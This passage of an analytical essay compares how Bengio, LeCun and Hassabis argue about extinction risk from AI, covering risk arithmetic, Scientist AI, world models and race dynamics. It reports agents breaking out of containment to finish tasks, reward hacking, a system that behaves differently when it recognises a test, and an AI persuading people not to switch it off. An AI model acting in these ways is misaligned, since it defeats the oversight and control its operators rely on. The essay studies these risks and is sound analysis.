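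Van Dyk (2026) reports in *Un des pionniers de l’IA dit qu’il est temps de «se réveiller»* that Bengio told Kapelos the agents were supposed to solve a particular task and were willing to sacrifice other aims to do it, such as behaving well and staying inside their containment. On that account, they escaped in order to do what people had asked of them. The phrase "their own goals" could therefore mislead viewers into picturing a machine with a private ambition, though it fits Bengio's 2023 definition, which includes any subgoals an entity sets while pursuing a goal that people gave it. His account is evidence that agents can break rules to finish a task, but it is weaker evidence about whether they want to survive.

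Bengio was more graphic that month on Tout le monde en parle, a popular French-language talk show in Canada. The host brought up the Anthropic researcher who had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and asked whether this was the "IA-pocalypse", a pun on the French initials for AI. Bengio hesitated and said, "Maybe." He then said that AI could create viruses and persuade people to help spread them, according to *Un invité de «Tout le monde en parle» tient un discours inquiétant*. Some viewers found the interview necessary, while others thought it lacked nuance.

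By November, Bengio thought things could go wrong sooner than he had before. In the edited CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he attributed this to the Hugging Face incident and the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, but gave no new date. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but he now spoke of the urgency of stopping the "crazy advance" towards systems that nobody is sure how to control. He wanted AI researchers to reconsider their work, and said that even the companies' safety staff were in some ways contributing to the danger.

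He also called himself "an optimist by nature". He said governments had acted within weeks when the pandemic came, without waiting ten years for a treaty. He thought fear of AI weapons might even lead to a world without war.

### A 1 percent chance of extinction

Bengio's best-known argument does not depend on a good estimate of the odds, whereas Hinton usually gives a number when asked for them. Speaking of extinction and lesser catastrophes such as the destruction of democracies, Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable" (quoted in Fortune (2025)). He meant that even people who think the risk is that low should want to act; 1 percent was not his own estimate.

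An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of human extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. Many people would think that risk worse than the certain loss of 80 million lives, because humanity could recover from that loss but not from extinction.

The 80 million figure isn't enough to decide which precautions are worth taking. That also depends on how much a precaution reduces the risk and what is lost by taking it. Suppose a delay in building more powerful AI would cut the risk by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, saving 8 million lives on average, and that the more powerful AI would have prevented two million deaths a year through better medicine. The delay is then worth it if it lasts less than four years. If it cut the risk by half, it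 would be worth it for up to 20 years. If it didn't reduce the risk at all, because laboratories in other countries carried on, every month of delay would be a loss. In general, a delay is worthwhile when *r* × *p* × *N* is greater than *d* × *t*, where *r* is the share of the risk it removes, *p* the risk, *N* the number of people alive, *d* the deaths per year that the new AI would have prevented, and *t* the length of the delay in years.

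Bengio's reply to the objection about delay is, in effect, that *d* is small. He wrote in 2023 that slowing down the riskiest work need not stop AI that helps scientists understand disease or climate change. He told CBS that most computing power goes into training future models, when people could use it to benefit from existing ones. This is persuasive for a short delay but less so for a longer one, because today's useful models were themselves the risky new ones a few years ago. He has said less about *r*, which matters just as much and depends on whether China and other countries would stop too.

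Another objection is that very small probabilities could justify anything. If a stranger threatened to end the world unless somebody paid him, there would be a tiny chance that he was telling the truth, and if the loss is large enough, the calculation seems to favour paying. This doesn't happen if the calculation counts only people now alive, because a one in ten billion chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of less than one life. The problem returns if it also counts future generations. If ten thousand trillion people might live in the future, the same chance means an expected loss of a million lives.

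Bengio's argument doesn't depend on those future people, and 1 percent is not a tiny probability. The hard part is showing that the risk is closer to one in a hundred than to one in ten billion, which takes evidence about the machines, such as the five steps and the incidents of 2026.

Taking the words "not acceptable" literally creates another problem. An opponent could claim a 1 percent chance that humanity will die out in a plague that advanced AI could have stopped. A rule against accepting any such risk would then forbid both building advanced AI and not building it, whereas comparing expected losses would at least allow a choice. Bengio drew a more modest conclusion from the same 1 percent when he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that researchers should try several technical approaches at once. The argument easily supports this, since research costs so little compared with the possible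 loss.

Bengio has also defended precaution with a story about two physicists. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and prepare. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio draws on this story and on the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe to distinguish caution in science from caution in decision-making. Scientists should not make claims they can't support, but a government can take precautions against something unproven.

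Szilard was right about the chain reaction, but one of his precautions was to draft the letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, that helped start the American atomic bomb project. He feared that Germany would build a bomb first. People who assume the worst about a technology may stop developing it or try to build it before their enemies do, and the AI companies that cite competition with China have chosen the latter.

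### An AI without goals

Bengio thinks the danger of AI comes from its goals, so his own research aims to build an AI that has none. In a podcast for the World Economic Forum, he traced the bad behaviour of current systems to goals "that we did not put in, that we did not control". In his 2023 post, he wrote that the safest kind of AI he could imagine has no agency at all, "only a scientific understanding of the world". His alternative, Scientist AI, would explain and predict without pursuing any particular outcome.

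Scientist AI could be used to check the actions of agents. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm before the agent took it, and other software would block the action if that probability was above a limit. The limit would have to be strict. If it were one in a thousand, an agent that took 10,000 actions, each just under the limit, would still cause about ten harmful events.

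Scientist AI would also have to understand an agent's plans, even if the agent was trying to hide them, so it would probably need to be nearly as capable as the agent. And a system that only predicts is easy to turn into one that acts. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to achieve some goal and have a program carry out each answer, much as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT. Bengio's design would therefore protect people only from systems whose owners chose to use it. He has accepted since 2023 that technical work is not enough, and in his post that year he also called for a ban on giving autonomy to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

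On CBS he explained what is wrong with current training by comparing AI systems to drivers. Developers reward the drivers for arriving quickly and put speed detectors along the road, so the drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. Some might even hack the detectors. In AI, getting the reward by cheating instead of doing the task is called reward hacking. Bengio would rather have a driver who believes that God is always watching and that hiding is impossible. The comparison shows why testing alone is not enough. But a devout driver still wants to get somewhere, so the comparison fits an honest agent better than an AI without goals. This may reflect a change in his programme, since he said in the same interview that his group now aims for results that could have an impact sooner.

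That group is LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio launched in June 2025 with US$30 million. It began inside Mila, his institute in Montreal. A grant from the Gates Foundation helped bring its funding above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero, which was planning to grow to more than 200 staff, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

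On 16 September 2026, four days before the CTV interview, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$214 million), roughly six times what it had raised by the time of the Gates grant. LawZero (2026) said it would spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing centre in Canada. In the same announcement it described today's leading systems as "designed to act autonomously and pursue their own goals". This goes further than Bengio's usual claim that the goals appear against the designers' intentions.

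LawZero is a non-profit so that it can stay "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Two governments may now supply most of its money, and the ministers who announced the funding talked about technological sovereignty and building AI "on Canadian terms" as well as safety. A system that any developer can use to check its agents would do more for safety than one that belongs to two countries.

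### Why he saw the danger late

Bengio says he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about losing control of superhuman AI, and understood its arguments. But he kept believing the field was doing good. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, his laboratory's systems were too incompetent to feel threatening, and he thought it hard to design safety measures for machines that nobody could yet describe.

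When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it handled language. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, though he thought the only fundamental changes were probably more computing power and more or better data. He had also been working for over two years on a method that might supply the reasoning that was still missing. He therefore revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

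The evidence explains why Bengio changed his mind in 2023. He gives a psychological explanation for why Russell's arguments had moved him so little in 2019. He told Remnick that for people working on a subject "it's more psychologically comfortable" to think it good for humanity than to think it destructive. In his post on the psychology of researchers, he wrote that people want to see their work as worthwhile, so they brush aside the idea that it could be terribly harmful or look for reassuring arguments. He also wrote that he often thinks of his grandson, then 20 months old, and that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away himself.

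Bengio thinks the same pressures help to explain why intelligent colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly. Nobody has experience of machines cleverer than people, so there are no statistics to settle the matter, and researchers keep the views they already have. He compares them to computer models that fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions where there is no data. He considers himself biased too, and advises taking account of every view that is consistent with the facts. In his view, that rules out both being certain of doom and ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction.

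This is generous to his opponents, but having a motive to believe something is not evidence that the belief is false. Someone could explain Bengio's own warnings in the same way, since he now runs an organisation whose purpose depends on the danger being real. To answer colleagues such as LeCun, who reject the danger for technical reasons, Bengio has to show that those reasons are wrong.

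## LeCun's case against extinction warnings

LeCun agrees with Hinton and Bengio more than his wording suggests. In June 2023 he said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He also considers today's chatbots unsafe. But he doesn't think machines smarter than people would try to take over, or that chatbots will lead to such machines, and he trusts engineers to find the dangers in time.

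LeCun made most of this case as chief AI scientist at Meta. In June 2025 Meta hired 28-year-old Alexandr Wang to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun then had to report to him. Fortune (2025) covered LeCun's reported departure that November. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs and still a professor at New York University, according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

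### In print and on air

LeCun's best-known lines circulated mainly as printed quotations. At a Meta research event for journalists in Paris on 13 June 2023, he told the BBC that the fears were "preposterously ridiculous". He seems to have meant something narrower than the headlines suggested, which applied the phrase to any threat from AI. In Digital Trends' *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*, the phrase refers to a superintelligence escaping human control. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported from the event that LeCun used the word about people accidentally creating a superintelligence that escapes before they notice.

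LeCun also made his remark that such concerns are "complete BS" in print, to the Wall Street Journal. 80 Level's *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"* repeats the remark. He gave print interviews to Axios in May 2026 (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) and to Fortune on 1 October 2026. He told Fortune that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Constantin (2026) in *'I think he's completely deluded'*.

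LeCun's recorded debates and interviews contain more of his reasoning than his printed interviews, which mostly give his conclusions. On 22 June 2023 he took part in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto, after recording a podcast interview with its moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, for the Canadian outlet The Hub. Later that year Brook Silva-Braga of CBS, who had recorded Hinton's warning in March, interviewed him about his disagreement with his fellow pioneers. Upcarta's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun talks about the future* (2023) gives the date of the 37-minute video as 16 December. He also gave a long interview to the podcaster Lex Fridman.

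### The wish to dominate

LeCun thinks people who expect machines to seize power are attributing to them the drives of a social species. He told The Hub that humans, like baboons and chimpanzees, are social and hierarchical, and that evolution gave them drives to dominate or submit. Orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly live alone, "don't have any desire to dominate anybody". In his view, this shows that the drive does not come with intelligence, so engineers who want a subservient machine can leave it out. Even among people, he said, "It's not the smartest among us that want to be the leaders generally."

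This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine would turn on people merely because it had become intelligent. It also partly answers Hinton's remark on CNN that there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, since there are many in politics. But a president and the physicists who advise him differ much less in intelligence than people and a superintelligence would.

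Hinton and Bengio, however, fear that a machine would seek survival and control as subgoals, not because of an inherited drive. Bengio described these subgoals to Griffiths in his own interview for The Hub.

The orangutan is also an awkward example for LeCun. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who debated on Bengio's side, told Griffiths that people have driven species extinct as a by-product of cutting down rainforest for money. Orangutans live in such forests, and humans, a cleverer species, endanger them even though most people have no wish to dominate them.

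LeCun's premise that intelligence brings no wish to dominate also supports his opponents, because by the same reasoning intelligence brings no wish to protect anyone. Tegmark and Bengio's side made this point in the debate by arguing that a more intelligent Hitler would have done more harm, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary that often doesn't name the speaker. The danger therefore depends heavily on the goals engineers give a machine and whether it keeps to them.

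### What language models lack

LeCun doesn't think engineers can reliably control chatbots. He told The Hub that they are "intrinsically unsafe", and in Paris he said that people who imagine chatbots causing catastrophes are right that they are unsafe. "But it's also not the future," he added. He expected something more controllable to replace them within five years, by June 2028.

Part of his reason is that these models write one word at a time and have to build on their own mistakes. LeCun has argued in lectures that if each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37 percent chance of staying on course, and one of 5,000 words less than 1 percent. This assumes the model can't recover from these mistakes. A model that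 can notice a mistake and go back has a much better chance, just as a person can finish a long calculation by checking it.

He also argues that chatbots lack a lasting memory, the ability to plan and a grasp of the physical world. "Most of human knowledge has nothing to do with language," he said, according to Citi Newsroom. An AI system can pass the American bar exam but can't load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could learn to do in ten minutes. He concluded that researchers are missing "something really big" that they need to match even a dog's intelligence.

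LeCun illustrates the point by comparing the data a child takes in with the data used to train a chatbot. His figures have varied, but in a typical version, developers train a large model on about 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At roughly 3 bytes each, that makes 90 trillion bytes, which would take a person about 300,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The child's two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them, and if each fibre carries one byte a second, they have carried 57.6 million × 2 million, or about 115 trillion bytes. By this estimate, a child has seen slightly more data in four years than the model has read.

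The result depends heavily on the rate assumed for the fibres, since the child would be far ahead at ten bytes a second and the model would be at a tenth of a byte. Bytes also measure how much data arrives rather than how much can be learned from it, and one second of looking at a kitchen is much like the next. A defender of LeCun could reply that repetition is useful, because a learner can only predict what comes next in a world that has some regularity. Blind children get no data through the optic nerve, yet they learn to reason and talk. They do touch things, move about and notice the effects of their actions, so their case supports LeCun's general claim about learning from the world better than it supports his arithmetic.

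The calculation also shows a limit of text, not of neural networks. Users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in roughly half an hour. LeCun knows this and plans to train networks on such material.

Hinton disagrees with LeCun about how much AI can learn from text, because he thinks predicting words really well requires understanding. Bengio is closer to LeCun. He told The Hub that current systems lack some ingredients of deliberate reasoning, but that many researchers are working on them and might need only a few years. "Can we take a chance?" he asked. He would worry even if human-level AI were 20 years away, because countries have spent decades doing little about climate change. LeCun told the BBC that human-level AI would take years if not decades, according to NDTV's *Meta Scientist Yann LeCun Dismisses AI Threat To Humanity* (2023), which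 overlaps with Bengio's range.

LeCun's argument about what chatbots lack is therefore mostly about when the danger might arrive and from which kind of system. It is a strong reply to anyone who expects the next chatbot to end the world. In May 2026 he was still telling Axios that AI tools are "not very good at reasoning" and that researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. But he is also trying to build the missing parts himself, so his argument becomes less reassuring as his research progresses.

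### World models and built-in limits

LeCun described his alternative in a lecture at Columbia University on 18 October 2024. More than 1,000 people came to hear about systems that can learn, remember, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe", as the title put it, according to Currin (2024), in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. The central part of his alternative is a world model, an internal representation of how the surroundings behave, which a system uses to predict the results of its actions. A person uses something similar when she decides not to put a glass on the edge of a table.

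The world model must ignore most detail, because it is neither possible nor necessary to predict how every leaf on a tree will move in the next second. In Paris, Meta presented I-JEPA, an early step in this direction. During training, I-JEPA learns to predict an abstract description of large hidden blocks of a picture instead of each missing pixel. According to Kahn, it needed less computing than many rival methods and did better on a wide range of tasks.

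In what LeCun calls objective-driven AI, the system uses its world model to predict the outcomes of several possible sequences of actions. It gives each sequence a penalty score that combines the task with a set of limits, then carries out the one with the lowest score. For example, a robot might have to fetch coffee across a room where a toddler is playing. The straight route takes 20 seconds but passes close to the child, and the long way round takes 35. If each second adds 1 point and coming close to a person adds 1,000, the straight route scores 1,020 and the long way 35, so the robot goes the long way.

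Developers teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples, but users keep finding wordings that get round the training. In LeCun's design the limits are part of the scoring, so they apply to every action whatever the user types. In the Munk Debate he also proposed building in emotions such as empathy, according to Video Highlight. Hinton later proposed a similar idea, AI with maternal instincts, but LeCun also wants the machines to be subservient, which a mother is not to her baby.

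The same robot could go wrong if the toddler wandered into the next room. Shutting the door on her takes 5 seconds and the straight route then takes 20, or 25 in total, so the robot shuts her in. It has broken no limit, but it has adopted a subgoal that involves controlling a person. Its makers could add a penalty for shutting doors on children, but then they would have to think of the next case. Bengio described this problem to The Hub when he said there will be a mismatch between what people write down and what they intend.

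LeCun might answer that a machine with a good enough world model would know that the toddler would be upset. It probably would, but the toddler's distress would also have to count in the score. A system that plans towards goals is closer to what Bengio fears than a chatbot that only answers questions. Bengio's design, Scientist AI, is meant to have no goals.

LeCun told Griffiths that he had a potential solution "which we haven't built" and so "we don't know if it works". A few sentences later he said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried." An untested idea is a good reason to continue the research, but it doesn't justify his confidence.

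### Turbojets and the off switch

LeCun compares asking how to make human-level AI safe with asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then, because nobody had built one. Engineers later made jets reliable enough to carry hundreds of people at a time across oceans. He expects AI to become safe in the same way, through difficult engineering, and doesn't expect anyone to switch on a machine and discover that it is a superintelligence. He expects researchers to first build something about as clever as a rat, test it inside a computer they can turn off, and correct it before going further. "And if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in Paris.

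This describes how most technology became safe. It also addresses one of Bengio's points, since a developer who starts small doesn't need to know the answer in advance. But the date weakens the comparison a little, because Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and an engineer who saw his drawings could have begun listing the hazards.

Jets also became safe partly through lessons from crashes. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators learned from the wreckage how repeated changes of pressure weaken a cabin. Tegmark objected in the debate that this gradual correction works for weaker technologies but not for superhuman intelligence, according to Video Highlight. Hinton likewise says that there is no second chance with AI. LeCun's stages are meant to produce the small failures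 first, but this would work only if small systems fail in the same way as large ones. Researchers can't learn from a machine as clever as a rat how a machine that recognises a test will behave during it.

LeCun's off switch has similar limits. Hinton argues that a system much cleverer than people could persuade them not to use it. That is a reason to test AI while it is only about as intelligent as a rat, but those tests would not help with the more intelligent systems that come later.

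LeCun's argument also relies on people behaving sensibly. In Paris he said humanity is not stupid enough to give unlimited power to systems it has not thoroughly tested in sandboxes, closed-off environments for running software. In the Fortune interview three years later, he blamed the Hugging Face break-in on sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He told The Hub that nobody has an incentive to build dangerous machines because nobody would want them, citing the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s as promising technologies that people gave up for safety's sake.

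The rocket he mentioned, Project Orion, would have used a series of nuclear explosions for propulsion. A 1963 treaty banned such explosions in the air and in space, and the project ended soon afterwards. Governments therefore helped to stop it, and Bengio wants them to play a similar role with AI. A dangerous product can still find buyers if the danger falls on somebody else or comes later, as with cigarettes. "You just don't build it" works only if everyone who could build it agrees, but Bengio's scenario requires only one laboratory that doesn't.

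In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between this technological revolution and earlier ones. He was talking mostly about jobs and today's tools. As a general claim, it would conflict with his own forecast that AI will become smarter than the people who design it, since earlier technologies such as the turbojet had no such prospect.

### The Munk Debate

Tegmark and Bengio argued for the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. Tegmark described three ways disaster could happen. An AI could relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones. A person could order an obedient AI to kill. Firms and armies that hand decisions to machines could also outcompete those that don't, until people no longer control anything and nobody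 needs them.

Mitchell's case differed from LeCun's because she did not expect superhuman machines in the foreseeable future. She also called it a fallacy to think a machine could be smarter than people in every way yet misunderstand a request to fix the climate so badly that it wiped them out. That argument is weaker against a machine that understands the request and goes on regardless, as a tax lawyer may know what legislators meant and still work around it. She was more persuasive on press exaggeration. In her interview for The Hub, she recalled reports that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and had lied to him. She said a person had typed every step and had suggested the hiring website.

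On misuse, LeCun argued that good people outnumber bad ones, have more funding, and will have more powerful AI. He gave the example of social networks, which already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. The example may not extend to engineered plagues, because a filter that misses one post in a hundred is still useful, but a defence that missed one plague in a hundred might not be. Mitchell preferred to rely on society's many layers of protection, and pointed out that terrorists can already find instructions for weapons without AI.

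The two sides were partly answering different questions. LeCun thought the danger was negligible because engineers would deal with it, and Bengio replied that proposing a solution means admitting there is a problem. Tegmark wanted companies to prove that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, as drug makers must. LeCun did not object to testing products, and cited the rules for automated driving systems, but he rejected limits on research. Mitchell and LeCun won by a swing of three percentage points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023).

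### Who gains from the fear

In the spring of 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft supported a plan for agencies to license the training of very large models. LeCun told the journalists in Paris that the companies behind it wanted to quash competition from startups and from open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a charge of regulatory capture. Its logic is that a licence that takes fifty lawyers to obtain would cost Microsoft very little but keep most universities out. He gave related reasons for opposing the six-month pause in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

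LeCun thinks open models matter because he worries about who would otherwise control the machines that answer people's questions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through closed AI systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". In Toronto he hoped for AI that millions of people would help build and check, as they do with Wikipedia. Hinton had raised the same worry on CBS, saying he didn't want big companies deciding what is true.

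Bengio objects that openness spreads the danger. He told The Hub that once many people have easy access to AI smarter than humans, it is "almost certain" that some will misuse it, by malice or by mistake. A model is also hard to take back once it is shared. Meta had recently given its LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but somebody put the weights online and many others were soon using them. LeCun's preference for openness is reasonable for today's models, since a single user can do only limited harm with them. With the machines Bengio has in mind, it would be bad for a few companies to have too much power, but people could still recover from it.

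LeCun's charge of regulatory capture fitted OpenAI better in 2023 than in May 2025, when Altman argued against government approval in the Senate, and it never fitted Hinton or Bengio. LeCun's employer at the time, Meta, also had an interest, since it was giving its models away and licensing would have hurt that strategy. He has kept the same views since leaving Meta, which suggests he wasn't merely defending its business. But his new company, AMI Labs, is building world models for industry, so he now gains if customers believe language models are a dead end.

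By 2026 LeCun had a different complaint about company heads, that they exaggerate. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios, because they have an interest in making their products sound powerful. In the Fortune interview he described the doom warnings as bad marketing, but also called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded". According to Constantin, he blamed effective altruism, a movement he associates with fear of AI, for "paranoia" inside the laboratories. Marketing and delusion are different explanations, since only delusion implies that the person giving the warning believes it, and neither settles whether the warning is true.

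LeCun also thinks the warnings do harm, and told Axios that they have left a small proportion of high-school students depressed. If he is right, scientists should be careful how they talk to teenagers about AI, but the students' depression is not evidence about how dangerous AI will be.

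## Hassabis's position that the technology should be built and its risks managed

Hassabis shares much of LeCun's confidence that engineers can make advanced AI safe, but he takes the danger seriously and signed the extinction statement. He has also spent his career trying to build the technology. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, sold it to Google four years later for a reported $650 million, and ran it until August 2026, when he handed over daily operations and became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. "I've been working towards AGI my whole life," he wrote at the time, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

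### Two fears

Hassabis and Hinton both called for strong regulation while in Stockholm for the Nobel ceremonies in December 2024. According to Newstalk ZB's *'Godfather of AI' says strong regulation needed* (2024), Hassabis told a news conference that the hard part was getting the rules right for "such a fast moving technology". He recommended "fast and nimble" regulation that would build on existing rules in fields such as health care and transport and adapt as AI developed. He saw the underlying question as what people want to use AI for and how everyone can benefit, which concerns how people deploy AI more than whether it might take over.

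In April 2025, Hassabis discussed the control of AI on 60 Minutes with Scott Pelley, who had interviewed Hinton there in 2023. Hassabis's two main fears were that bad actors would use AI for harmful ends and that people might fail to keep control of AI as it becomes more autonomous and powerful, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*.

In June, Anna Stewart of CNN interviewed Hassabis at a festival in London, and he called the same two fears more pressing than job losses. He asked how to keep powerful systems away from bad actors but still "enable good actors to do many, many amazing things" (Eadicicco and Stewart, *Google’s DeepMind CEO says there are bigger risks to worry about*). In February 2026 he told the BBC in Delhi that research into the threats needed "to be done urgently" and asked for "smart regulation" of "the real risks"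 (summarized in Bernama's *Google's AI Boss Calls for More Research on Threats Posed by AI*, 2026).

These two concerns correspond to Hinton's fears of misuse and takeover. But in the CBS and CNN write-ups, Hassabis doesn't explain how people would lose control, gives no odds and never mentions extinction, whereas Hinton gives viewers an argument about subgoals and a percentage.

LeCun would point out that restricting access also has a drawback, since whoever restricts it controls the technology. In an interview with Axios (2025), Hassabis called Google a "huge proponent of open science and open source", but warned that it is harder to stop bad actors from repurposing open models.

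### How soon

On 60 Minutes, Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. In Delhi ten months later, he predicted it within eight years, or by early 2034, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Panda, 2026). The end of his range had moved only slightly, to a little more than a year earlier. He has since been less exact about timing and sounded more excited. In June 2026 he said that people would look back and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for people to predict what follows (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In August he wrote that AGI felt "close at hand".

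Hassabis sets a demanding standard for AGI. Mathrubhumi quotes him as saying that a general system shouldn't win gold medals at the International Maths Olympiad and then slip on elementary maths, which he calls "jaggedness". He also said current systems could plan over the short term but not the long term. LeCun criticises much the same weaknesses but expects a different kind of system to replace language models. Hassabis told the Delhi summit that the path to AGI combines the knowledge in today's large models with the planning and reasoning of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He thinks researchers already have most of what AGI requires.

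In a conversation with Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory", according to the transcript of the World Economic Forum's podcast.

### What he hopes to gain

Hassabis told Pelley that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, he said, and AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He also expects "radical abundance", meaning the end of scarcity. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that a "new golden era of discovery" would follow a turbulent transition of about a decade.

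AlphaFold is the best reason to believe Hassabis that disease could end within a decade. Working out the structure of a single protein could take researchers years, and AlphaFold predicted 200 million structures in one year. But a protein's structure is only an early step towards a medicine. Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to turn this work into drugs, and about five years later Fortune discussed with Hassabis whether its first cancer drugs might enter clinical trials in 2026. Trials take years because doctors have to wait and see what happens to the patients, and designing a drug faster doesn't shorten the wait. A decade therefore looks optimistic even if AGI arrives on his schedule.

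AlphaFold also isn't AGI. It answers one kind of question and pursues no goals in the world, so it is close to the kind of AI that Bengio would let continue. Hassabis could reply that a general system would do for every science what AlphaFold did for one. That may be true, but the general system is the one he fears losing control of. Some of the work between AlphaFold and a general system also has little to do with medicine. In 2025 CBS reported that DeepMind was training its Gemini model to book tickets and order things online, which makes it more autonomous. By August 2026 Google had disbanded the AlphaFold team, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026).

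The speed of change Hassabis forecasts would make regulation harder. At Stanford he said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. That would be a hundred times as much change per year, or about a decade of the Industrial Revolution every five weeks. He asks for "fleet-footed" regulation, but few legislatures can pass a law that quickly.

### If somebody else would build it anyway

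Hassabis's case also depends on the belief that abstaining would achieve nothing, because large benefits alone don't justify risking everyone's lives. He has said that AGI is inevitable. If so, a careful developer can't remove the risk by staying out, and it matters who gets there first. In November 2022, weeks before the release of ChatGPT, he said he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* that Hassabis compared some people in his field to experimenters who don't realise they are holding dangerous material. That view of his rivals would give him a reason to want to stay ahead of them.

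His critics dispute his claim that AGI is inevitable. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, discussed it with two people involved in *The AI Doc*, a 2026 film in which Hassabis also appears. Shapira says in the episode, *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, that people still have "choke points and tools" for stopping development but probably won't for long. Advanced chips are an obvious choke point, because only a few factories can make them. If governments could use these choke points to stop everybody, whether AGI was built would depend on their decisions.

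Even if somebody would build AGI anyway, joining the race doesn't necessarily make it safer. Suppose that without Google, another company would build AGI with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If Google joins, it has a one in three chance of finishing first, and in that case its care cuts the risk to 5 percent. The overall risk falls to about 8.3 percent (a third of 5 plus two thirds of 10). But competition from Google also gives the other companies a reason to hurry. If hurrying raises their risk above 12.5 percent, the overall risk is higher than if Google had stayed out.

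Some evidence, such as Hinton's account of why Google released its chatbot, suggests that companies push each other to move faster. Elon Musk and Sam Altman started OpenAI in 2015 partly so that someone other than Google would reach AGI first. People at each laboratory could therefore believe that they were the careful ones and should be ahead.

Hassabis warned at Stanford of a "race to the bottom", but Google is still under pressure to take part in it. When Alphabet announced his new job, observers were still waiting for a more powerful Gemini model they had expected in June. Alphabet's shares fell 4 percent that day, amid wider concern that Google was falling behind, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

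Hassabis's good intentions also don't bind his employer, Google. In the documentary *The Thinking Game*, he insists that DeepMind's breakthroughs should not be used for commercial or military gain. City AM's reviewer, in *This future of AI is examined in this exciting new movie*, thought him sincere but "somewhat too trusting of his benefactors". In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons and surveillance.

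Hassabis's job gives him an obvious motive to conclude that the benefits are huge and the risks manageable, but it doesn't explain why he would want rules that could delay his own products. If he is right that his taking part lowers the risk, he can consistently call the risk real and still build the technology. He would contradict himself if he refused a chance to slow down along with everyone else.

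### A standards body and a slowdown

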